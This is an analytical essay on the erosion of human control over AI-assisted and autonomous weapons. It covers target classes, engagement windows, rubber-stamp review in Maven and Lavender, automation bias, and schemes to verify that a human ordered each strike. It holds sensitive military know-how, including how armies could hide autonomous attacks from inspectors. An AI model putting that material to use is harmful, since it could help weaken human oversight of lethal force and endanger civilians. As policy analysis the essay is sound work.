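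Air defence may be one way that target classes widen. Ukraine began using interceptor drones with human pilots against Russian attack drones in August 2025. By June 2026 it had destroyed dozens of Russian drones with AI-driven systems, according to *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026), a blog post introducing a New York Times report. The post describes the aim of such systems as destroying Russian drones "(or vehicles and soldiers)". Hardly anyone would object to targeting drones, but the phrase in brackets extends the target class to people.

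The effects of a wider target class and a longer engagement window multiply. If the drone in the example searches for any military truck instead of only tanks, it might mistake 4 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets instead of 1 per cent. Fifteen minutes would then produce as many false matches as an hour did before. If the army also doubled the window and bought drones that searched twice as fast, the expected number of false matches would rise from 0.125 to 2. A different office might approve each change, without any office approving the sixteenfold increase as a whole.

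### Groups of targets

An army can also widen the range of targets a weapon can choose from and still call the weapon semi-autonomous. The American directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", described as "a discrete group of potential targets", and the weapon may then choose a target within that group. Parked aircraft at a Russian airfield seem to qualify as such a group, so a Spiderweb drone that chose between two bombers could still have counted as semi-autonomous.

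It is less clear how large a group can be. An operator might select the aircraft on one stretch of tarmac, on the whole airfield, on five airfields, or even every military aircraft on the ground in a region. Each is a finite group that the operator could outline on a map. An entire type of target, such as any armoured vehicle, would be too broad, but Just Security notes that the directive does not specify how tightly an operator must define the group.

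If the operator defines the group by place, a longer window also changes what is in it. A truck that drives into the outlined area an hour after launch becomes a potential target, although no person has seen it.

American drone strikes in Pakistan went through a similar change, even though people still made every decision. At first the United States mostly attacked people it had identified by name. From 2008 it also carried out "signature strikes" on unidentified people whose behaviour matched a pattern that analysts associated with militants. Armed men travelling together might fit the pattern, in a region where many men carried rifles. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a US Army War College paper, treats these strikes, submarine warfare and landmines as precedents for the loss of human control over autonomous weapons.

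Targeting people who matched a pattern, rather than those on a list of names, made many more people potential targets because anyone can come to match a pattern. A rule that a human must approve every strike limits the engagement window but not the target class. It would not have prevented this change, because a human did approve every strike.

### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine

The best evidence that a weapon in this war chose its own target and killed someone comes from a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for the New York Times that Russian operators had sent a small Molniya drone towards a particular petrol station. Near the station, the drone was to choose the exact target itself, most likely a propane tank. It hit a wall instead, and the explosion killed a 19-year-old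 student and two men.

Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. They reported that the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, along with code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

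The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio. The evidence that the drone selected its target is weaker. The computer and the terrain images could have served only for navigation, so that claim depends mainly on the code, which Ukrainian officials and experts have described. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) cites Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system caused civilian deaths.

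The drone may not qualify as autonomous under the American definition, because a person had chosen the petrol station and the propane tanks there might count as a discrete group. The window was also short, since the drone chose for itself only near the end of its flight. The target class stands out, however. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia was testing these drones against military recruitment offices and against pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. Even a drone that recognised such a tank perfectly could be attacking a civilian object. And the deaths came from a failure to steer around a building, an error that a count of false matches leaves out.

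A Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in 2024 would be a more extreme case, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, claimed in 2026 that ten drones had cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, reports that the drones sent back no video. When the company checked the site afterwards, using drones with human pilots, it saw a wrecked truck and the bodies of two soldiers. Fighting on that part of the front was heavy, so something else might have killed them. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and its officials say that humans make the final decision.

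Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, is a better source. He said in July 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

Later Russian attacks are harder to classify. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, but a drone that navigates by itself may still be flying to coordinates that a person chose. Kryzhanivska also reports that Russia has sent dozens of jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective. Analysts think one purpose is to train and calibrate autonomous systems for future attacks.

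### When commanders kept or tightened the limits

Armies sometimes narrow what a weapon may do, often after it has hit the wrong target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later recommended that operators have more control over the system. Because the victims were allied aircrew, the army had a strong reason to investigate and could easily identify the dead.

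Mistakes led to tighter rules for drone strikes as well. In 2013 President Obama required "near certainty" that a strike outside active war zones would not kill or injure civilians. In January 2015 an American strike near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border still killed two hostages, an American and an Italian. Officials had not known they were there.

Germany's submarine campaign in the First World War shows that such limits may not last through a major war. Under the rules of the time, a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone and began sinking Allied merchant ships there without warning. In effect, it replaced a decision about each ship with a wide area and a broad target class. That May a submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,100 civilians, and after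 an international outcry Germany curtailed the practice for a time. Bell writes that it resumed unrestricted attacks in 1917 under strategic pressure, which helped bring the United States into the war.

Armies also hold back before anything has gone wrong, as the operators of Anduril's Altius drones did. According to Just Security, there was no known report as of July 2026 that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Just Security attributes such restraint partly to technical problems, including hacking, unexpected surroundings and attacks on the wrong targets. A commander who keeps a short engagement window because the software is unreliable has less reason to keep it once the software improves. If he is losing, he may also decide to accept more mistakes.

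Commanders can tighten a limit after a mistake only if they learn of the mistake. The aircraft that Patriot crews shot down belonged to their own side, and newspapers around the world reported the sinking of the Lusitania, so both incidents became known. Small Wars Journal warns that drones operating without a data link may leave few operator logs or video recordings. If such a drone strikes a civilian van behind enemy lines in the sixth hour of its search, its commander may record only that the drone did not return.

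## Looser supervision by human operators

An army moves decisions from people to software when it lets a weapon attack for a longer period or attack more kinds of target. It can also leave every decision with a person but give that person less chance to think about it. The written procedure then hardly changes, because a person still approves each decision.

### Approving, vetoing and watching

Suppose one officer is responsible for 60 strikes an hour. At first he approves each target separately, which gives him a minute for each. His staff then save time by presenting all 60 as a list. He can still cross out any target he doubts, but he signs only once, and his signature does not show how many entries he read. Later the software attacks each target after 30 seconds unless he vetoes it. Finally, it attacks without waiting for his approval, and he watches the strikes appear on a map and has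 to notice for himself when one looks wrong.

Much of this loosening is gradual. A minute can become 50 seconds, and a list of 60 can become a list of 70. The change from approval to veto is different in kind, because it reverses what happens when the officer does nothing. If someone calls him away from his screen, a system that needs his approval doesn't fire, while a system that gives him only a veto attacks. In American terms, this is also where a semi-autonomous weapon becomes an operator-supervised autonomous one. A ban on treating silence as consent would therefore be fairly clear, but an officer could comply with it by approving every target without reading about it.

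Official assurances of human control can cover even careless approval. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official promises that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That could describe an officer who studied each target for an hour or one who signed a list of 60 targets without reading it.

### The attention calculation

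The time a person can give to each decision is a matter of division:

average time per decision = number of operators × time each has available ÷ number of decisions

The United States began an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, alongside an Israeli one. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have before it had the Maven targeting software. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

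In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed as authentic, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said the military had used AI to attack 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or one every 173 seconds. The pace then slowed. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

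These figures measure how often the United States struck a target. They do not show how long anyone spent reviewing each one, because many people can review targets at once and can start weeks before the first strike. The table shows how the average review time per target depends on the number of people reviewing 1,000 targets.

| Reviewers | Hours each | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 86 seconds |
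| 1 | 10 | 36 seconds |
| 10 | 10 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 10 | 12 minutes |
| 100 | 10 | 1 hour |

So 86 seconds would be the true average only if one person had reviewed every target on the day itself, without a break. The Pentagon has not released the figures needed to calculate the actual average. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives a count of users, but most of them may never review a target.

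An average time per target can also hide a bottleneck. If a hundred analysts each spend an hour per target and pass every target to one commander, he has 36 seconds for each in a ten-hour day. That may be enough if he only confirms that the analysts have finished, but it is not enough if he has to weigh the military gain against the likely civilian deaths.

When reviewers hurry, the number of mistakes they miss can grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose a staff has 200 hours of reviewing time a day, 2 per cent of the proposed targets are wrong, and the chance of missing a wrong target after t minutes of review is e^(−t/5). These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

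| Targets a day | Minutes for each | Wrong targets proposed | Share missed | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24 | 10 | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 20 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 80 | 55% | 44 |

Going from 1,000 targets to 2,000 doubles the mistakes operators must catch and halves the time they have to catch each one, so they wrongly approve almost seven times as many targets.

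Supporters of these tools can answer that good software lets a reviewer do more in each minute. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led American forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left a lot of information unused because it had too few analysts. Software that found the relevant photograph at once could make a six-minute review better than a twelve-minute review without it, but only if the reviewer spent the six minutes on the photograph.

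### The first day in Iran

The American company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post and the Guardian, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets in the Iran campaign, located and ranked them, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. A reviewer who relied on the system at every stage would have had few independent checks left.

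Press reports often credited the targeting to Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to Defense One (2026), this misdescribes Claude's role, since it was one part of Maven. Claude may no longer be part of Maven. In October, Palantir's technology chief said the Pentagon had already replaced it without any effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

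On the first morning, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts are as high as 175. A preliminary American investigation found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026), and outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake.

The fullest account of what went wrong comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The headline overstates the findings, in which reliance on AI was one of several causes. American databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. By 2017 walls separated the school from the neighbouring base, and a satellite image from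 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

Outdated data could have led to the same strike on the school without any AI. Even reviewers with an hour for each target would have failed to identify the school if they had checked only the database. Lawfare argues that the use of AI in targeting is not the real problem, and cites an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification.

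But the reports also say that some staff expected Maven, which had cut hours of their work to minutes, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not do so in the Minab case. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

CNN's sources described a different failure, in which staff dismissed correct warnings instead of relying too much on a system that gave none. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck it. The two accounts may concern different programs or different kinds of warning.

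The Pentagon had also cut the staff who looked for such mistakes. Erfan writes that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such official reviewed the Minab site. Ten people dividing the work of reviewing all 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day would have had six minutes for each target, while one person would have had 36 seconds.

The United States chose when to attack and was in no danger of defeat, so it could have spent another week on the list. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. An army fighting for survival in a major war could more easily claim that another week was not feasible.

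### Why people accept the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people either to act on a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. The staff who expected Maven to flag stale data seem to have made the second error.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the best-known military example of the first. On 23 March a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a radar-homing missile. The aircraft's identification signal was not working. Britain's defence ministry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising threats, not false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have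 changed its classification as the Tornado changed course.

Ten days later, Patriot batteries mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes an officer who ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired, although the crew believed that decision was still theirs to make.

The Pentagon's advisory panel noted that the Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 American and allied batteries. The system therefore had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate could lead to deaths. The crews had learned to trust it in exercises with a very different mix of targets.

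Distrusting the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. Training aims to teach operators when to trust the system, which is harder than teaching them general suspicion.

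Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested reliance on AI in a 2024 study of a representative sample of 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

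The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake, so the result does not show how a trained crew would behave on its third night without sleep. It does suggest that an army might reduce the bias by training its operators well, and might make it worse with a short course that gave them confidence but little else.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, reported experiments in 2024 that came closer to a decision to kill. Volunteers decided whether briefly shown images contained enemies or civilians, and whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decisions in most cases and became much less accurate. These volunteers were also civilians, and a real crew would probably stop listening to a system that was often wrong. But a crew would have less reason to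 stop listening to a system that was right 99 times in 100, and less practice at noticing its errors.

Studies of doctors better show how far professional training helps. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only 20 per cent correctly, and even the most experienced rated only 46 per cent correctly.

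Training people specifically to use AI does not remove the problem either. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course in using AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with help from a language model, whose advice they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others.

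Some of the differences between medicine and war suggest that human supervision is less reliable in targeting. A radiologist can often learn from a later biopsy whether she was right, but an officer who approves a strike on a building behind enemy lines may never find out who was inside. Years of experience may therefore teach him little about his own mistakes.

Long reliance on AI may also weaken the skills a supervisor needs. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced specialists in Poland who looked for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI, the specialists found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28 per cent before. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. If the effect is real, soldiers who use targeting software every day may gradually lose the ability to tell when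 it is wrong.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most specific claim about review time in a real war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly used AI to estimate how likely each man in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. Yuval Abraham reported on it in April 2024 for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he handled dozens of targets a day, spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to make sure the person was a man, and felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

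According to these sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Checking whether a target was male would have caught very few of these errors, because most of the people wrongly marked were men.

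At 20 seconds per name, reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours, so 20 officers could finish it in little more than a ten-hour day. At ten minutes per name, the same officers would need about 31 ten-hour days. Israel had far more than a day to review the names, and an officer who handled 50 targets at 20 seconds each would have spent only 17 minutes on them. If the account is accurate, the reviews were short because of a decision about their purpose, not simply because officers lacked time.

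The Israeli military rejected this description. It said it did not use an AI system that identified terrorists or predicted whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful. In this reply, the military gave no figure for how long these examinations took.

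The sources were anonymous, and outsiders have no records to check the 20-second figure against. Both accounts could also be partly true, since an army can require independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. The rule would then do little to ensure that officers think at that step.

### Making operators slow down

One remedy is an interface that forces operators to check before they approve an attack. *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) gives the example of a weapon that will not accept approval until the operator has used other sources to confirm that no civilians are near the target. Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" control with "mindful" control, which would include such checks and require users to be attentive and aware of their own biases, fatigue and ignorance.

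Experiments offer some support for such interfaces. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) gave 199 people an AI adviser for choices about healthier meals. Designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the advice, reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) found in two experiments on judging criminal defendants that wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgment.

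The time such a check takes is a weak objection when the target is a building or something else that doesn't move. Checking 1,000 targets for three minutes each takes 50 hours, which five people can do in one ten-hour day. A recent satellite image would have shown the football pitch in Minab. The objection is much stronger for a mobile rocket launcher that may drive off in five minutes, and decisive for an incoming missile.

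The greater danger is that people learn to bypass the check. If CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon's software already had warnings, and officials ignored them. If operators can dismiss a warning with a click, they will probably stop heeding it within a week of heavy fighting. A block that only a senior officer can lift would last longer, because a named officer would have to approve each exception. But a commander in a hurry could let more and more people lift it.

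An army could instead limit how many targets one person may approve in an hour. A limit of ten would allow an average of six minutes per target. Reviewing 1,000 targets would then take 100 hours, which ten people could do in a day. The limit leaves little to judgment, and an auditor could check it against the system's log. It would fail if the army counted a list of 50 targets as one approval or used untrained reviewers. An officer could also approve ten targets in the first minute and then wait for the next hour to begin.

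ARI warns that brief supervision becomes rubber-stamping, and wants American law to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous attack, with exemptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds would allow 720 decisions an hour, and is a quarter of the 20 seconds that the Israeli officer described as a stamp of approval. The minimum might prevent the most extreme rubber-stamping by drone operators, but it would be nearly worthless as a standard for reviewing a planned strike.

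Software can do some of the checking too. Since Minab, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people missed. The Decoder mentions a similar tool that would automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a human. Armies are likely to keep using such tools under pressure because they take almost no time. They would have been useful in Minab if the second source was more recent than the first. But each added check gives the human another reason to assume that the target has already been checked, and a second program that uses the same outdated database will repeat its errors.

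Mindful control would be harder to keep. Holland Michel writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, so an army in a hurry has to give up either speed or mindfulness. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has proposed a similar standard, "meaningful human deliberation", which would make human reasoning a fixed requirement for using force. Both standards usefully describe what the person should be doing, whereas older ones often list only the equipment and procedures around him. But attention is a matter of degree, and a log that records only the time and the word "approved" doesn't show how attentive the operator was. Holland Michel suggests that investigators could judge an operator's conduct against a reasonable standard of mindfulness after something has gone wrong. That may make operators more careful, but it wouldn't protect the people already harmed.

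Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that demanding control over capable machines is micromanagement, and that humans should shift from control to command. Many Western armies already work this way with people. A commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to decide the rest. This approach would survive pressure for speed better than any of the other proposals, because it doesn't require a human to attend to each strike. But it relies on trust and shared understanding. A commander could expect a lieutenant who saw children in the yard to question the order, even if the commander had not mentioned a school. The paper gives a mixed "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of the principles.

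An army could test whether its operators were still making real decisions. Airports test their screeners by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and counting how many they notice. Targeting staff could insert known mistakes, such as a clinic listed as a barracks, among the real proposals, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from attacking them. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 in January and 5 of 20 in June, their commander would know that supervision had weakened, even though a human had approved every target in both months. Stopping the tests to save time would require an order from the commander.

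## Whether an enemy could see and punish the loss of human control

A commander can test his own operators by planting mistakes among their targets, but his enemy sees only the strikes. Two enemies can restrain each other only if each can recognise a breach and retaliate in a way that hurts. Gas is fairly easy to recognise because mustard gas blisters the skin and leaves traces that a laboratory can identify, but a burnt-out truck looks the same whether a pilot or a computer chose it as a target.

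Investigators ran into this problem in Libya. Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reproduces the United Nations text and a news article in which experts disagreed about it. The UN panel wrote that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which describes how they were set up but doesn't establish whether any drone attacked that way. One of the experts, Jack McDonald of King's College London, said it was hard to attribute a death to any one weapon because long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting. The panel had also worked mostly from a distance, using testimony and social media. The French site Theatrum Belli doubts that anyone could have confirmed the drones were fully autonomous without equipment to intercept their radio signals.

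### Clues on the battlefield

A captured drone is probably the best evidence of whether a person controlled an attack. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, explains what investigators can learn from one. If it has no means of receiving commands, it very likely flew and attacked on its own. If it has no chip suited to AI, it probably could not have chosen a target. Finding such a chip is much weaker evidence that the drone chose its own target, because the same chip can help a piloted drone stay on a target a person picked.

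A description quoted by TechRadar says a Russian Molniya, the type of drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, has "only a camera and a computer". Russia can still reply that a person had chosen its destination. Denial would be easier with the V2U, another Russian drone. Ukrainian intelligence says it can find its own targets, but UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports that an operator can also fly it manually, over a connection that uses a Ukrainian mobile SIM card. Russia could therefore accept every finding about a captured V2U and still maintain that a pilot had been flying it.

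A recovered drone's flight logs could show which mode it was in, if the finder can read them. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. The finder is also usually the enemy, so the drone's owner can accuse it of inventing the evidence.

An army could probably hide a few autonomous attacks more easily than a fleet of autonomous drones. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes Russia as reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day of a type that selected targets and could strike without an operator's approval. Suppose one in fifty of these drones left a wreck with readable proof that it had chosen its own target. At 40 launches a day, the enemy would have a 55 per cent chance of finding at least one such wreck on the first day and a chance of over 99 per cent within a week. These figures assume that each wreck is an independent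 chance to find proof, but encryption that defeats analysts once may defeat them every time, which would make the true chance lower.

An enemy would find it harder to discover how far the army has loosened its limits. Captured code might list a drone's target classes, and a log might show how long the drone had searched. But supervision is loosened in a headquarters, and the wreckage of a missile doesn't show whether an officer spent twenty seconds or twenty minutes on the target.

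Drone attacks that continue under heavy jamming do not prove that humans have lost control. Even if jamming has cut every radio link, a pilot may be steering by cable. From 2024 Russian forces made growing use of drones that trail an optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both Russia and Ukraine turned to these drones partly because machine vision was not yet good enough. A drone may also be finishing an attack on a vehicle that its pilot marked before losing contact, or flying to coordinates set in advance.

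Very fast reactions can be stronger evidence that a weapon fired without a human decision. If a gun fires at a soldier a tenth of a second after he first comes into view, no person decided to shoot him in that time. But an enemy has to know when the weapon first detected the soldier, and a drone may have been following him for ten minutes with a pilot's approval to attack. An army could also program its weapons to wait a few seconds before firing, though this would make them somewhat slower. And an enemy can't use reaction times to tell whether a person controls a drone that hunts slowly for hours.

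In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) suggests counting the groups within a swarm that act independently, because human control of many such groups would require an unrealistic number of operators. Kallenborn warns that drones on pre-programmed routes can look much the same, so a stronger sign of autonomy is a swarm that changes its behaviour when something unexpected happens.

An intercepted video signal from a drone suggests that someone could have been watching, but the absence of a signal proves little because the pilot may be controlling the drone through a cable. An intercepted order to let drones attack without human approval would be strong evidence, but publishing it would warn the enemy that someone was listening, and the enemy could call it a forgery.

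Leaks can reveal what happened inside a headquarters. Israeli officers described twenty-second reviews of targets, which nobody could have learned about from a weapon's wreckage. Their account appeared six months into the war, and the army denied it.

### Recording the human decision

Arms inspectors have traditionally relied on things they can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart with neutron detectors. No comparable instrument can show that a drone needs human permission to attack. Even if inspectors read the drone's software, its owner could load another version within minutes of their leaving.

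Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, accepted that proving the absence of an autonomous option in software was "virtually impossible". They proposed proving something else, that a person had ordered a particular attack, and doing so afterwards. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The operator's console records what was on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who the operator and commander were. The army keeps this record.
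2. A device called a "glass box", whose design is public, turns the record into a short code called a hash and adds the time. Altering a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. The console sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fired. If the weapon holds the code and the command came first, the two were in contact.
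4. An international organisation collects the codes. If it later doubts that a person ordered a strike, it asks for the full record, computes the hash again and compares.

Altmann would let the army wait to share the information until it no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. The organisation could pick strikes at random or respond to complaints. He thinks the cost would be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

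The scheme would stop an army from fabricating a record of a human decision after its drone had destroyed a school. It might also expose some rubber-stamping, because the record would show how quickly the operator went from selecting a target to attacking it. But the record would still be valid if the operator accepted every suggestion from the software. An army could also keep a secret stock of drones without glass boxes, which would leave no record.

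Jamming is a more basic problem, because the third step needs a working link at the time of the attack. For weapons that destroy themselves when they strike, Altmann suggests sending the drone's data back to the console just before the strike, which also needs a link. A jammed drone would leave an incomplete record whether its pilot had chosen the target earlier or the drone had chosen it. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still have to work out rules for these weapons and study ways of cheating.

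In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann were more confident, expecting such records, together with inspections and national intelligence, to persuade every member that the risks of cheating outweighed its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Those benefits are less hypothetical now that drones face jamming every day. The delay also matters, because a government that expects to lose the war within months has little to fear from a finding against it next year.

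A later paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers building the check into the weapon with tamper-resistant devices that could either report on an AI system's behaviour or enforce rules on it. A country could switch off a device that only reported, but the arrangement might last if both sides wanted it and each could respond when the other stopped reporting. A device that enforced a rule would be much more binding, though the idea is still speculative. How to translate a promise into a rule that a machine can check is also an open question. This seems fairly easy for "no search longer than ten minutes" but not for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

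### Why armies resist inspection

An army that proves it is keeping a promise of human control may also show an enemy how to defeat its weapons. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see this trade-off as an important obstacle to arms control. For example, an enemy that learned how a drone's software recognises a tank could learn how to disguise one. Continuous monitoring would catch changes made between inspections, but it might also raise false alarms. Lamberth and Scharre imagine other states mistaking an ordinary software update on the eve of a conflict for a breach.

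States are cautious about inspections even in peacetime. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), none has taken place. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University studied 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Some rules, such as the ban on blinding lasers, hold without oversight, but few armies are tempted to break that ban.

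States could instead ban something visible. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms hunting people could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever their software does. Inspectors could check for weapons mounts and bomb bays. Altmann agrees that banning every armed uncrewed vehicle would be best for verification, but about 40 countries already have armed drones and he does not expect those countries to give them up soon. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones, so neither seems likely to agree to such a ban while they are fighting.

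### Whether copying the enemy hurts him

An enemy that recognises a breach still has to respond, and the obvious reprisal is to loosen control of its own weapons. Reprisals with gas would have left both armies fighting in masks over contaminated ground. It is less clear that both sides would regret handing decisions to machines.

Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that opposing autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict without anyone intending it. He compares them to trading programs, which sometimes interact unexpectedly and crash a market within minutes. He also cites a war game at RAND, an American research organisation, in which players set their forces to "full auto" to show resolve. The machines then used force in a situation their commanders had not foreseen, and the conflict escalated. People can sometimes prevent such escalation. In 1983 the Soviet officer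 Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly because of a gut feeling and partly because he did not fully trust the system.

These examples mostly concern the danger of starting a war. In a major war the fighting has already begun, but it could still widen. Sauer points to uncrewed vessels that can follow submarines carrying nuclear missiles. A government that feared losing its submarines might feel pressure to use its missiles first. But a war game can only show that something could happen, not how often it would, and most drones target trucks and guns rather than nuclear forces.

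Harm to civilians deters an army only if it cares about the civilians at risk. Much of the fighting between Russia and Ukraine takes place over Ukrainian towns. If Ukraine answered Russian autonomous attacks there with its own, many of the civilians in danger would be Ukrainians under occupation, so the reprisal would partly punish Ukraine itself.

Sauer also explains why armies want autonomy. One person can direct dozens or hundreds of machines, which no longer need a radio link and give off fewer signals for the enemy to detect. Above all, they react faster. Altmann notes that against a roughly equal enemy, a delay of seconds can mean losing the target or the weapon. If both sides become equally fast, speed may no longer give either an advantage, but each still needs fewer operators and loses fewer drones to jamming.

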